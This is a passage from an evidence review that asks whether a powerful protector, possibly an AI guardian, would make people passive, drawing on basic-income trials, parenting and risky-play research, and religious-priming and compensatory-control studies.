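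Alaska's dividend comes from the state's oil wealth and has no planned end. It averages $3,900 per household each year, according to *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work* (Peck, 2023). In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had previously followed a similar path, and found that the dividend left overall employment unchanged. They suggest that local spending of the dividend created jobs, which could have offset some people's decision to work less. The employment result therefore doesn't show that the dividend had no effect on individuals' willingness to work.

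Finland's trial in 2017 and 2018 involved unemployed people, so it compared a basic income with the benefits they would otherwise have received. Bernhard and colleagues report that Verho and colleagues' evaluation found no effect on employment. If these people had been out of work mainly because taking a job meant losing benefits, more of them should have taken jobs when they could keep the payment while working.

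Reviews of the smaller American programmes seem more favourable. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned payments at random and published employment results, the average effect on employment was a rise of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the 30 paid 500 or more people, and averaging across trials can give small, imprecise ones as much weight as large ones.

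*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, goes further and concludes that cash strengthens employment. It relies partly on recipients' own accounts and on studies without random assignment, which can mislead. In the OpenResearch trial, for example, incomes rose over time in both the recipient and control groups, so anyone who followed only the recipients could have credited the payments with a rise that would have happened anyway.

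Lottery winners get richer without gaining a protector, so they provide a purer test of the income effect. They also tend to work less. Vivalt and colleagues judge that the response in their trial was arguably larger than in an early American study by Imbens and colleagues and a Swedish study by Cesarini and colleagues, but smaller than in a recent American study by Golosov and colleagues. The ranking is uncertain because it depends on how quickly winners spend their prizes, which these studies mostly had to assume.

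The lottery results show that people can work less even when they don't expect anyone to look after them. So if a guardian made people richer, some of them would probably cut their hours even if they thought the money came from luck.

### Free time, training and new businesses

Recipients in the OpenResearch trial recorded their days in a phone app. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure and some on travel other than commuting. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time on childcare, exercise, looking for work or self-improvement. Recipients did not get better jobs either, and the researchers could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. In Germany, by contrast, enrolment in training or education rose by about 3%.

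Whether more leisure counts as passivity depends on why people took it. Vivalt and colleagues argue that recipients' choices show how much they value time away from work. That seems right for someone who gives up an hour's pay for an hour's rest and bears the full cost. But the extra leisure brought recipients no lasting gain in reported well-being, which improved in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level.

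The payments also made recipients somewhat more willing to take financial risks, including in a test with real stakes, and more interested in starting a business. They were not significantly more likely to start one, though the estimates are consistent with an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points, and the effect seemed to grow over the three years. The businesses were modest, such as printing T-shirts or putting a vending machine in a block of flats. Three years of payments may be too short to make a new business feel safe.

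The charity GiveDirectly has made a much longer commitment in rural Kenya, where its trial of cash payments covers 14,474 households in 295 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. Some villages were promised $22.50 a month per adult for 12 years, others were promised the same monthly amount for two years, and a third group got $500 at once. In *Universal Basic Income* (2023), Banerjee, Faye and colleagues found that the long-term payments did not change the total amount of work. People moved from working for wages to working for themselves, and the villages gained more businesses with higher profits.

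The Kenyan trial also comes unusually close to isolating the effect of expecting future help. *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* reports that after two years, people in the long-term and short-term groups had each received $540. Only the long-term group could expect more, with ten years of payments still to come. Banerjee and colleagues found noticeably smaller economic gains in the short-term group, the opposite of what we would expect if anticipating support made people passive.

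The insurance effect could explain this, because people are less afraid to start a business when they know they will have food for the next ten years. But the $500 lump sum did at least as much for business as the long-term payments, although it came with no promise of further help. Lack of money to invest may therefore have held people back more than fear of failure. People with a long-term income can also save more of each payment, since they don't have to keep a reserve for when it stops.

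Other evidence from poorer countries supports the same conclusion. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, cites an analysis of 115 studies covering 72 unconditional cash programmes. On average, the payments increased both income and the amount people worked. Support can increase effort when people are idle because they can't afford seeds, tools or a bus fare to work. This is less likely where most people who want to work can already afford to.

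### Longer searches for work

Unlike a grant, unemployment insurance usually stops when the recipient finds a job. Someone who gets €240 a week in benefits and is offered a job at €400 a week gains only €160 by taking it. The insurer can require a certain number of applications, but it can't easily see how much care goes into them, so job search is another case of hidden action.

The OpenResearch payments, which continued after people found work, lengthened the average spell without a job by 0.8 months, from 7.8 months. Vivalt and colleagues consider this increase small compared with what studies of longer unemployment benefits would suggest. We would expect this difference if people on unemployment benefits search longer partly to avoid losing them, and not just because they can afford to.

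A longer search might still be worthwhile if it leads to a better job. A worker with no savings may have to accept the first offer, even if a better one would have come a month later. The evidence, mostly from Europe, is mixed. Vivalt and colleagues cite Centeno, Caliendo and colleagues, and Nekoei and Weber as finding that more generous unemployment benefits lead to better jobs, while several other studies found no improvement. Many of these studies could measure job quality only by pay or by how long the worker stayed. The OpenResearch trial collected detailed data on hours, benefits, training and working conditions, and still found no improvement.

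### Does support create lasting dependency?

People can work a little less while they receive money without becoming dependent on it. If support creates dependence by gradually weakening the habit of working, the effects should grow over time and continue after the payments end. If families also pass on the habit of relying on support, their children should work less too.

The effects in the OpenResearch trial grew over time, but recipients searched harder for work in the final year, and some of the gap in employment closed as the payments neared their end. After the payments ended, the remaining differences in employment and earnings were smaller and no longer statistically significant. This looks more like people making use of temporary money than losing the will to work or losing touch with the job market, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some lasting harm.

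Unemployment benefits seem to have little effect after a few years. Price and Song cite research by Schmieder and colleagues in which the effect of extending benefits had faded three and a half years after the benefits ended.

Price and Song's own results are more worrying. They used administrative records to follow participants in the Seattle and Denver experiment for four decades. Two years after the payments stopped, adults who had received them were working about as much as those who had not. But over the whole period after the experiment, recipients earned an average of $1,800 a year less, with most of the difference appearing between the ages of 50 and 60. They were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits, though not significantly more likely to receive them.

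One possible explanation is that recipients saved some of the money and retired earlier. They may also have missed out on skills and promotions while working less, or come to value free time more. Savings alone seem unlikely to explain the whole effect, because lifetime earnings fell by about $3 for every extra dollar of government support. That estimate already adjusts for the passage of time, so a dollar saved in the 1970s could not normally replace that much income, even with interest.

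There are reasons to doubt an effect that large. Price and Song could match only about half of the participants from families with several children to later records. Roughly 43% of such families lived in Seattle, where Riddell and Riddell found that random assignment had apparently failed among couples. Some of the later difference in earnings could therefore reflect differences between the families before the experiment began.

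The evidence that dependency passes to children is weaker. Children whose parents received the payments were about as likely to work as adults as other children were, and Price and Song could rule out a difference of more than 1.9 percentage points. They also found no significant overall effect on the children's earnings or applications for disability benefits. A few smaller groups showed effects, but running many tests is likely to produce some such findings by chance.

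Disability insurance may be different. Price and Song describe research by Dahl and colleagues in which parents' receipt of disability benefits made their children more likely to receive them too, but not more likely to receive other benefits. This suggests that the children learned from their parents how to apply, because we would expect children who had picked up a general reluctance to work to claim other benefits as well.

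### Why small grants may be a poor guide to a guardian

Most recipients in the trials had good reasons to stay connected to the job market. The payments were usually too small to replace a full-time wage, and recipients knew when the money would stop. OpenResearch's partners repeatedly reminded participants of the final date. A worker who leaves a job for three years may struggle to find another, which is less of a worry for someone with lifelong support. Lottery prizes and Alaska's dividend avoid the time limit, but the dividend is small and lottery winners live among people who still have to work.

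People who are already comfortable may also cut back on work more when given money. In the OpenResearch trial, those who began above the poverty line seemed to cut their earnings more than those below it, and Golosov and colleagues found a similar pattern among lottery winners. A guardian that made everyone rich might therefore reduce work by more than we would expect from the effect of small payments to people on low incomes.

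Trials also don't test how a national scheme would be paid for. EconfIP's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) points out that if progressive taxes fund a basic income, only low earners gain money overall. Everyone else pays more in tax than they receive, and higher tax rates can discourage them from working. A guardian that produced the extra wealth itself would not need those taxes, but its support could also make human work much less necessary. Participants in these studies could still earn money by doing things that other people needed, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people would cope with a loss of purpose if others no longer needed their work.

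## Protective parents and what children learn to do

Childhood is a better test than income support of whether protection stops people becoming capable in the first place. Most people who receive income support already know how to earn a living, whereas children still have almost everything to learn. Ben, the teenager who can't read a bus timetable because a parent has always worked out the route, is an example of what might go wrong.

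Most of the research compares children of more protective parents with children of less protective ones, and both groups know roughly how much protection to expect. One well-known procedure with babies comes closer to comparing a known protector with a hidden one.

### Lost practice and the secure base

Psychologists have two ideas about protective parents that seem to conflict. One is that when a parent steps in, the child loses practice at handling problems. A boy whose mother settles all his quarrels never learns to settle one himself, and has no reason to think he could. *A Systematic Review of "Helicopter Parenting"* links this to the theory that people need to feel free to make their own choices and confident in their abilities, both of which a controlling parent can undermine.

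The other idea comes from attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed in the decades after the Second World War. A small child who is sure that a parent will help if something goes wrong can stop watching for danger and explore. Ainsworth called such a parent a secure base. If she was right, reliable protection should make children explore more and therefore learn more.

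Both ideas can be true, because they concern different things that parents do. Suppose two fathers each make sure that a five-year-old daughter leaves for school with her shoes tied. One ties them himself. The other waits two minutes and finishes the job only if she hasn't managed it. Both girls can count on tied shoes, but after a hundred mornings one has had a hundred tries and the other has had none. (The girl with the patient father might just sit out the two minutes, which would be moral hazard. He can prevent that by helping only after she has tried, since he is there to see.)

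### The Strange Situation

Ainsworth designed the Strange Situation to show how babies about a year old use a parent as a secure base. A mother and baby enter an unfamiliar room full of toys, and the baby is free to play. A stranger joins them, and the mother leaves for about three minutes and comes back. She then leaves again, and this time the baby is alone until the stranger returns, and then the mother does.

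Researchers record how much the baby explores and, above all, how the baby reacts at the reunions. Babies with a secure attachment may cry when their mother leaves, but they go to her for comfort when she returns and soon play again. "Avoidant" babies ignore her or turn away. "Resistant" babies want to be held but are angry and hard to soothe. These labels describe the baby's relationship with that parent, not how brave or able the baby is.

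In 1970 Ainsworth and Silvia Bell reported on 56 babies who had been through the procedure. The babies explored most when alone with their mothers, less when the stranger came in, and least when their mothers left.

During the separations, adults watch the baby through a one-way mirror and cut the episode short if the baby gets too upset. The baby is about as safe as before but doesn't know it, and plays less. So in this setting, babies explore more when they know they are protected than when the protection is hidden from them.

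A baby whose mother leaves also loses her company, which could explain some of the difference. In a 1981 experiment by Sorce and Emde, all the mothers stayed in the room, but some read a newspaper. Their 15-month-old babies explored less than babies whose mothers were free to respond, so a mother's company does not seem to be enough. But playing with toys in a safe room isn't reckless, so these studies can't show whether a secure base also encourages foolish risks.

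### Overparenting and anxious children

Overparenting, or helicopter parenting, means controlling, protecting and helping children more than suits their age. *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring's Mental Health* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 44 studies with 21,607 participants, most of them young adults. It found weak correlations between overparenting and both anxiety (0.16) and depression (0.20). With a correlation of 0.20, roughly 56% of people with above-average overparenting would have above-average depression, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

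The link with anxiety was stronger among adults (0.175) than among adolescents (0.113), as we might expect if help does more harm once people have outgrown the need for it. But people with more protective parents were also slightly more satisfied with their lives (a correlation of 0.09). Hu and colleagues did not combine results on self-efficacy, the belief that one can cope, although they suggest that overparenting damages it. *Decline in Independent Activity* (Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund, 2023) describes a related study of mothers watching their young children work on a problem. Children whose mothers took control or gave unrequested help were less likely to believe that they controlled what happened to them.

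About 83% of the studies that Hu and colleagues used measured parenting and mental health at a single moment, so they can't show which came first. Anxious children attract protection, which alone could produce the correlation. Suppose 20 in every 100 children are anxious by temperament, and overprotection has no effect. Half of the anxious children have overprotective parents, as do 30% of the other children.

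| | Anxious | Not anxious | Share who are anxious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overprotected | 10 | 24 | 29% |
| Not overprotected | 10 | 56 | 15% |

Overprotected children are almost twice as likely to be anxious, and the correlation is about 0.17, even though the protection has harmed nobody.

### Training parents to step back

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing how parents behave and seeing what happens to the children. Parents of anxious children often rearrange family life around their children's fears, for instance by answering for a daughter who is afraid to speak to strangers. Psychologists call this accommodation. It brings relief, but the child never finds out that the fear would have passed.

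Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to one of two treatments. One group had cognitive-behavioural therapy, a standard treatment that addresses anxious thoughts and behaviour. In the other group, only the parents saw a therapist, in a programme called SPACE.

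SPACE teaches parents to accommodate less while telling the child that they understand the distress and are confident the child can bear it. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a plan for a Dutch trial, describes how parents choose one accommodation to reduce, announce the change in a letter to the child, and keep to it before moving on to another.

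The letter resembles the announcement that Buchanan's Samaritan could not make believable, because a loving parent will want to give in when the child cries. SPACE gives parents extra help with such reactions. Their task is also easier than the protector's in the flood example, because a child's distress usually passes, whereas someone who is refused rescue can die.

Children whose parents went through SPACE improved about as much as those who had therapy themselves, according to independent evaluators, parents and children. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come with time. Accommodation fell more under SPACE, but it also fell when only the child had treatment. Those parents had no training in stepping back, so they probably accommodated their children less because the children had become less anxious. This effect of children's anxiety on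 parents' behavior also makes the overparenting correlations hard to interpret.

SPACE may also work partly by changing other aspects of how parents treat their children. Lebowitz, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2021), in *Moderators of response to child-based and parent-based child anxiety treatment*, looked for factors that might predict which children in the trial did better with which treatment. By parents' ratings, therapy for the child worked better when the mother had shown little negativity towards the child during a puzzle task. SPACE worked better when she had shown more and the child also had a high level of the hormone oxytocin. These findings need repeating because the researchers searched through 39 possible factors. A trial described in Veeva's *Parent based treatment for adolescent anxiety* compares SPACE with another programme for parents, which should help to show whether reducing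 accommodation adds anything to general support.

Programmes that try to prevent anxiety have had modest results. Komrij, Scheper and colleagues worked with the parents of 148 very timid Dutch children aged three to six (*Early anxiety prevention through a live, online group-based parenting program*, 2026). Some parents learned to be less overprotective and to help their children face their fears in small steps, while others got a book of general advice. Parents in the programme then rated their children about a third of a standard deviation less anxious than the other parents rated theirs. The gap was similar a year later but no longer statistically significant. In Sweden, *Evaluating a program to prevent anxiety in children of anxious parents* (2025) found a similar difference in parents' ratings of symptoms but no significant difference in anxiety disorders assessed by interview.

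Parents who have spent weeks on a course may be inclined to see an improvement, so the interviews deserve more weight. The Dutch programme taught parents both to stop doing something and to start doing something new, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

### When an adult takes over

In *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (2021), Leonard and colleagues found that four- and five-year-olds gave up sooner on a task after an adult had stepped in and finished a difficult one for them. The experimenters decided which children got this help, so the result can't be due to helpless children attracting more of it.

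The experiment covers only minutes, so it can't show whether years of such help make children helpless as adults. It also doesn't show why the children stopped trying. They may have expected the adult to finish the next task too, which is the kind of passivity the claim about a guardian describes, or they may have concluded that they were bad at such tasks.

Hiding the help can keep a child from feeling incompetent or expecting a rescue, but the child still misses the practice. If a father secretly telephones the school whenever his son falls out with a classmate, and the teacher quietly sorts it out, the boy doesn't learn to make up after a quarrel. He may even come to think he is good at it, and not discover otherwise until his first job.

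### Risky play and safety gear

Ellen Sandseter, a Norwegian researcher, defines risky play as thrilling physical play with a chance of injury, such as climbing high, going fast, using sharp tools or exploring out of sight of adults. Its supporters think it teaches children to judge danger. *Risky Play and Children's Safety* reports that parents recognise that restricting young children may put them at greater risk once they become more independent.

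A 2015 review of 18 studies, led by Mariana Brussoni, concluded that the health benefits of risky outdoor play outweighed the dangers. Ramsden, Jerebine and colleagues, including Sandseter and Brussoni, updated it in *Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years* (2026) with 74 studies. Risky play was generally associated with more physical activity and better wellbeing, but the effects were small, and only five studies were randomised trials. Children who did more play-fighting, however, tended to be more aggressive.

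Few studies have measured whether risky play teaches children to handle risk. Ramsden and colleagues found only two that measured either this or injuries. In one, a programme of risky play improved children's ability to spot dangers in a computer test, but not their behaviour in the playground. In the other, children who tried more kinds of risky play had more injuries, though the link was weak among those with good self-control. Teachers and parents often say that children learn from small accidents, and they may well be right, but their impressions are weaker evidence.

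A child in protective gear still does everything without help, but falls hurt less. Barbara Morrongiello and colleagues had children aged 7 to 12 run an obstacle course with and without the gear. When wearing it, the children ran faster and tripped, fell and bumped into things more often, and the effect was larger in those who liked thrills. Morrongiello also found that parents will let children take more risks in safety gear, so protection can lead the people in charge, as well as the people protected, to accept more risk.

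Results from a real sport were less clear. *A pilot case crossover study of the use of padded headgear* followed 40 young Australian footballers and found no overall difference in knocks to the head or body. Boys had more body contacts when they wore the headgear, but with so few players this could easily be chance.

On the obstacle course, children were bolder and clumsier in safety gear but no more passive, and they got as much practice as they did without the gear.

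### Children's lost independence

Gray and colleagues argue that a long decline in children's freedom to play and travel without adults is a main cause of their worsening mental health. In England, the share of primary school children whose parents let them walk home from school alone fell from 86% in 1971 to 35% in 1990 and 25% in 2010. In the United States, the share who walked or cycled to school fell from 48% in 1969 to 13% in 2009. The suicide rate among American children under 15 rose 3.5-fold between 1950 and 2005, and another 2.4-fold by 2020.

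Many other things changed over those decades. In Scientific American's *Is Too Little Play Hurting Our Kids?*, the sociologist Corey Keyes accepts that play is good for children but suspects that its decline may be another sign of poor mental health, not the cause. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who campaigns with Gray for more independence, thinks the loss of independence matters but doesn't by itself explain when mental health worsened. He points out that girls in many countries began needing psychiatric care at about the same time in the early 2010s, when they got smartphones. The English figures support this objection, since most of the fall in independence had happened by 1990.

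Studies that follow individuals provide limited evidence. *Neighborhood Social Processes and Adolescents' Depressive Symptoms* reports that teenagers who felt more capable of getting around their neighbourhood later had fewer symptoms of depression. In Scotland, Dodd, Cordwell and colleagues (2026) linked outdoor play between the ages of two and four to mental health later in childhood, in *Early outdoor play predicts trajectories of child mental health*. But few parents let a two-year-old play outside alone, so the Scottish study is evidence for playing outdoors, not for playing unsupervised.

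The best evidence that Gray and colleagues offer on supervision comes from Zurich, where researchers compared five-year-olds who could play outside alone with others in similarly well-off neighbourhoods where traffic made this too dangerous. The children with more freedom spent twice as long outdoors, had more than twice as many friends, and had better physical and social skills. Parents in the neighbourhoods with dangerous traffic often took their children to the park, but this didn't make up for the difference, partly because the parents stopped vigorous or risky play.

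### Being available and taking over

Adults apparently discourage play in a Zurich park and encourage it in the Strange Situation. Age could explain some of this, since a one-year-old needs a parent nearby much more than a five-year-old. The adults also behaved differently. In the Strange Situation the mother lets the baby play and responds when the baby needs her, whereas the Zurich parents interfered with the play. Older children may still want an adult within reach. In research that Ramsden and colleagues reviewed, a Canadian kindergarten teacher described children who made sure a grown-up was nearby and watching before they climbed a tree. They then checked the ground and tested the branches themselves.

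The evidence therefore best supports a distinction between a protector who is available and one who takes over. SPACE also relies on this distinction, because parents stay close and sympathetic while they stop doing things for the child. None of this research shows that children do worse just because they know someone would rescue them from serious harm.

Which problems a guardian prevents therefore matters more than whether it hides. If people knew about a guardian that prevented only disasters, they would still run their own lives, and some might be more willing to try things. A hidden guardian that removed every difficulty would deprive them of practice as much as a parent who always ties a child's shoelaces.

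Adults who discovered they had a guardian would differ from these children in ways that mostly reduce the danger. They already know how to cook, argue and earn a living, although skills can fade with disuse, as happens when people rely on automation. They can also see which abilities are worth keeping and practise them on purpose, which we can't expect of a four-year-old.

However, children have a reason to learn that people would lack under a guardian that planned to stay for ever. They know they will have to manage without their parents one day, and most parents want them to be able to. Children under such a guardian would also grow up learning from adults who had themselves had less and less experience of coping with emergencies.

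## Belief in a protecting God or government

A guardian would be harder to see than a parent. The closest thing to one in ordinary life is the God many believers picture, who is powerful, benevolent and able to step in unseen. According to Nautilus' *Thinking About God May Encourage Risk-Taking*, about 97% of Americans whose God is the biblical one report having had divine protection at least once.

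Psychologists can prompt one group of people to think about God before making a choice, then compare their choices with those of a group not prompted to do so. Whether or not God exists, both groups have the same real protection, so any difference between them must come from what they are thinking. These experiments are therefore closer to the comparison the claim needs than most research on insurance or income support. The comparison is still imperfect, because believers in both groups know about their protector and differ only in whether they are thinking about it.

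### Taking risks with God in mind

Religious people tend to take fewer risks than others with things like drugs, gambling and fast driving. Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015), in *Anticipating divine protection?*, suspected that this is because people see such behaviour as immoral. They predicted that thoughts of God would make people bolder about morally neutral risks, such as skydiving.

In their first two experiments, volunteers unscrambled ten short sentences. For half the volunteers, five of the sentences contained words such as "divine" and "spirit". Psychologists use this technique, called priming, to bring an idea to mind without drawing attention to it. In one experiment, the volunteers then rated how likely they were to do each of 40 risky things. In the other, they rated how likely they were to take a risk they had already been considering. Both times, those who had seen the religious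 words gave higher ratings.

In another experiment, participants could earn an extra 25 cents and finish two minutes sooner by looking at very bright colours, which they were told might damage their eyes. The colours were in fact harmless. Of those who had just read a paragraph about God, 95.5% accepted the offer, compared with 84.3% of those who had read about something else.

Kupor and colleagues also tested their idea outside the laboratory, with advertisements that a social network displayed about 450,000 times. An advertisement for skydiving got more clicks when it began "God knows what you're missing!" than when it began "You don't know what you're missing!" Mentioning God reduced clicks on an advertisement about how to bribe people, and made no clear difference to one for video games. But very few people clicked on any of the advertisements, and clicking on one for skydiving doesn't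 show that a person would go skydiving.

Three more experiments supported the idea that people felt protected. Participants who had read about God thought activities such as backcountry skiing were less dangerous. Answering questions about their relationship with God made people bolder only if they saw God as a reliable source of support. When participants lost their winnings in a rigged game, those who had read about God felt more negative towards God than those who had not, as if God had let them down.

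In *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?*, Gervais, McKee and Malik (2020) repeated the first two experiments with 1,104 people, about four times the original number. They published their plans in advance and consulted two of the original researchers about the design. The table gives the effect of the religious words in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that people became more willing to take risks.

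| Experiment | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 risky activities, original | 61 | 0.57 | 0.04 to 1.09 |
| 40 risky activities, repeated | 556 | 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.30 |
| A risk of their own, original | 202 | 0.32 | 0.04 to 0.60 |
| A risk of their own, repeated | 548 | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.06 |

Neither of the new results is statistically significant, and the second is in the opposite direction from the original effect. Combining all four experiments gives an effect of 0.17, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.42, so a small effect is still possible. About six in ten of the new participants believed in God, and they reacted no differently from the rest, which is hard to explain if the original effect came from expecting God's help.

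The original paper's run of successes is also a reason for doubt. If the effect were real and each of the eight experiments had a 60% chance of detecting it, all eight would succeed less than 2% of the time. Kupor and colleagues reported eight successes, most of them only just statistically significant, which suggests that the published results overstated the effect. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a second failure to replicate the effect, from a set of student projects that Boyce and colleagues published in 2023.

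### Asking Christians directly

In December 2023 Cindel White, Chloe Dean and Kristin Laurin, who had also worked on the original paper, published an experiment that did find an effect. They studied American Christians because this group is known to believe in a God who protects them from harm (York University, 2023). The 631 participants each described a risk they had considered taking in their social life, career or leisure, such as moving somewhere new for a job. Later they rated how willing they were to take it in the next three months.

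Before giving their ratings, half of the participants read an instruction to think about "God's influence over what happens in your life". The others read only an instruction to think about how likely they were to take the risk. Those who had thought about God were slightly more willing to take it.

Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted and tried to oblige. To check, White and colleagues asked them what the study was about, and more than 90% of the guesses had nothing to do with God or religion. If the two groups were the same size and everybody guessed, fewer than a fifth of those told to think about God can have guessed that the study concerned God or religion.

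According to Nautilus, White thinks the earlier attempts failed because unscrambling a few religious words does not activate people's beliefs about God strongly enough to affect their decisions. That may be right, but then the first experiments by Kupor and colleagues should not have worked either, since they used the same puzzles. The new result therefore supports their idea but not those first experiments.

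It also leaves open why the Christians became more willing. Some may have expected God to keep them safe, while others may have concluded that God wanted them to take the new job, which would be a reason to take it even if they expected no help. In *Taking a leap of faith*, Chan, Tong and Tan found that religious words increase risk-taking and offer a third explanation, that thoughts of God make people feel more in control. If they are right, these results are a poor guide to how people would act under a guardian that visibly made their decisions for them.

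Even if the result is correct, it only weakly supports the prediction that people will become reckless. The participants reported intentions they did not have to act on, and moving for a better job may be a sensible risk that fear had stopped them from taking. Most had presumably believed in God for years. If they needed a deliberate reminder to become slightly bolder, simply knowing about a protector may have little effect on most daily decisions, just as airbags may not change how people drive if they never think about them.

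The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test because neglecting precautions could kill. DeFranza and colleagues reported in 2021 that people in more religious parts of the United States complied less with stay-at-home orders. The researchers attributed this to resentment at losing a valued freedom, not to a belief that God would keep the virus away. Someone who went to church during the pandemic may have felt protected, or may have accepted the danger because worship mattered more. To distinguish these motives, researchers would need to compare equally devout people who disagree about whether God prevents illness.

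### Less effort, but more self-control

Laurin also studied whether thoughts of God make people passive. Medical Xpress' *Belief in god cuts two ways, study finds* (2011) describes six experiments with 353 college students, which Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons published in 2012. They expected thoughts of God to give people less reason to work towards a goal, because an all-powerful God might settle how things turn out, but more reason to behave, because an all-knowing God sees everything they do.

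In one experiment, engineering students did a sentence puzzle with or without religious words, then made as many words as they could from a set of letters. The researchers told them that a good score predicted success as an engineer. Among students who thought outside forces could influence their careers, those who had seen the religious words made fewer words. In an experiment on temptation, students who cared about healthy eating ate fewer biscuits after reading a passage about God. By this account, a student who thinks about God before an exam may revise less but also be less inclined to cheat.

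The experiments averaged about 60 students each. An experiment that splits 60 people into two groups has a roughly even chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, so the results need repeating with many more people. Similar puzzles did not affect risk-taking in the experiments by Gervais and colleagues, which is another reason for caution.

The drop in effort is also hard to explain as reliance on a protector because of who shows it. Laurin told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the effects did not depend on people's beliefs and that even atheists showed them, since everyone knows what the idea of God means. But atheists don't expect God to provide a career, so if they also try less hard after seeing the word "divine", the cause can't be a deliberate decision to leave the work to God.

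If the two effects are real, a hidden guardian would have neither, and a known guardian's influence would depend on whether people thought it judged them. A guardian that only rescued people would give them no new reason to resist temptation, but one that also watched and disapproved might make them more restrained, as monitoring made drivers safer when they could earn a discount.

### Turning to God when life feels out of control

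In these experiments, people think of a protector and then change their behaviour. Compensatory control theory reverses the order. According to this theory, people find a random world frightening, and those who feel unable to control their own lives put more faith in something that can impose order, such as God or the government. For example, a farmer whose irrigation pump has broken may put more faith in a God who sends rain.

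If the theory is right, comparing people with strong and weak faith in a protector has the same problem as comparing children with more and less protective parents. People who trust the government most may do little to help themselves because they already felt helpless, not because their trust made them passive.

Kay and colleagues tested the theory in 2008. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues describe the experiment and their attempt to repeat it in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019). In the original experiment, participants recalled something pleasant that had recently happened to them, either an event they had controlled completely or one they had not controlled at all. Those who recalled an uncontrolled event then expressed more belief in a God who controls what happens in the world, but no more belief in God as a creator, so the appeal seemed to lie in God's control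 rather than in religion generally.

The original experiment had only about nine people per group, and most later studies that included the same test were also small. Together with the original, they suggested an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, but the interval ran from about 0.25 to 0.96.

Hoogeveen and colleagues, who included Kay, recruited 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States. Participants rated how much God or a similar being controls events, from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

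| Country | After recalling an event they controlled | After recalling an event they did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2.76 | 2.55 |
| United States | 3.20 | 3.37 |

The theory predicts higher numbers in the last column. The American number is only very slightly higher, and the Dutch one is lower. After allowing for how religious each person was, Hoogeveen and colleagues calculated that the Dutch data were about five times as likely if the memories had no effect as if they had the predicted one. The American data were 11 times as likely.

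This was a careful repeat of the original experiment, which now looks like weak evidence. But it was a poor test of what happens when people really lose control, because the memories did not make participants feel any less in charge of their lives. One American's uncontrolled event was a dinner at which a neighbour had quietly paid the bill, a pleasant surprise that is unlikely to make anyone need a God to restore order. Van Elk and Lodder had similar trouble in seven earlier experiments, in which they found no evidence that several standard methods change how much control people feel.

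Hoogeveen and colleagues then ignored the memories and looked at how much control people said they had in life generally. Americans who felt less in control believed more strongly in a controlling God, but the Dutch showed no such link. The American link was modest. If we picked two Americans who differed in both respects, the one who felt less in control would be the stronger believer probably just under 60% of the time, compared with 50% if feeling in control and belief were unrelated.

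The difference may arise because the Dutch have other sources of security. Hoogeveen and colleagues point to the country's welfare system and suggest that faith in government or science may do for the Dutch what faith in God does for some Americans. That is plausible, but they did not measure faith in government, and the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish the cause.

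The causation behind the American link could also run the other way. People who believe that God decides what happens may reasonably conclude that they have less control over it. A one-time survey can't distinguish this from the theory's explanation. The difference matters for a guardian because only the reversed explanation implies that believing in a powerful protector makes people feel less able to act.

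### Dependence on government

Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay applied the theory to politics in a 2012 paper on why people avoid learning about important problems. In one experiment, participants read either a complicated or a simple description of the economy. Those who read the complicated one felt more helpless and more dependent on the government, trusted the government more to manage the economy, and were less interested in learning about the economy.

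Shepherd and Kay explain this as people protecting the trust they rely on. When people can't judge a problem themselves and need to believe that somebody competent is handling it, they find bad news about it threatening and would rather not hear it. Avoiding the news would be a form of passivity.

But the process in this experiment began when participants felt they understood the economy less well. They already knew they had a government, so the result does not show that announcing a competent guardian would make people stop learning. It does suggest that people would scrutinize a guardian less if nobody could follow its actions than if it explained them, which would be dangerous if it ever made a serious mistake.

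Leaving the economy to officials can also be reasonable. One person can't change interest rates by reading about them, and might use the time better on something else. But it does harm when nearly everyone reasons this way, because voters who know nothing about a problem can't tell whether their government is solving it.

A powerful protector might also encourage effort. In 2014 Kay, Laurin and colleagues reported that reminders of order in the natural or social world made people more willing to work towards their goals. Effort is more attractive when its results are predictable. A student has more reason to work if she knows that the examiner marks fairly than if she knows that the examiner will pass her anyway.

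Both examiners control the outcome, but how she responds depends on whether her own work still affects her mark. A guardian that kept the peace and enforced fair rules would resemble the fair examiner, and people who knew about it might try harder. A guardian that made sure everyone succeeded would resemble the other examiner, as would Yudkowsky's AI that tops up a person's earnings to a million dollars.

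*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment that offers some evidence on how people react to depending on a machine. Of the respondents who read about government work done by people, 45.4% felt a lack of control, compared with 81.6% of those who read a description that stressed the government's dependence on AI. The second group also trusted the institutions less.

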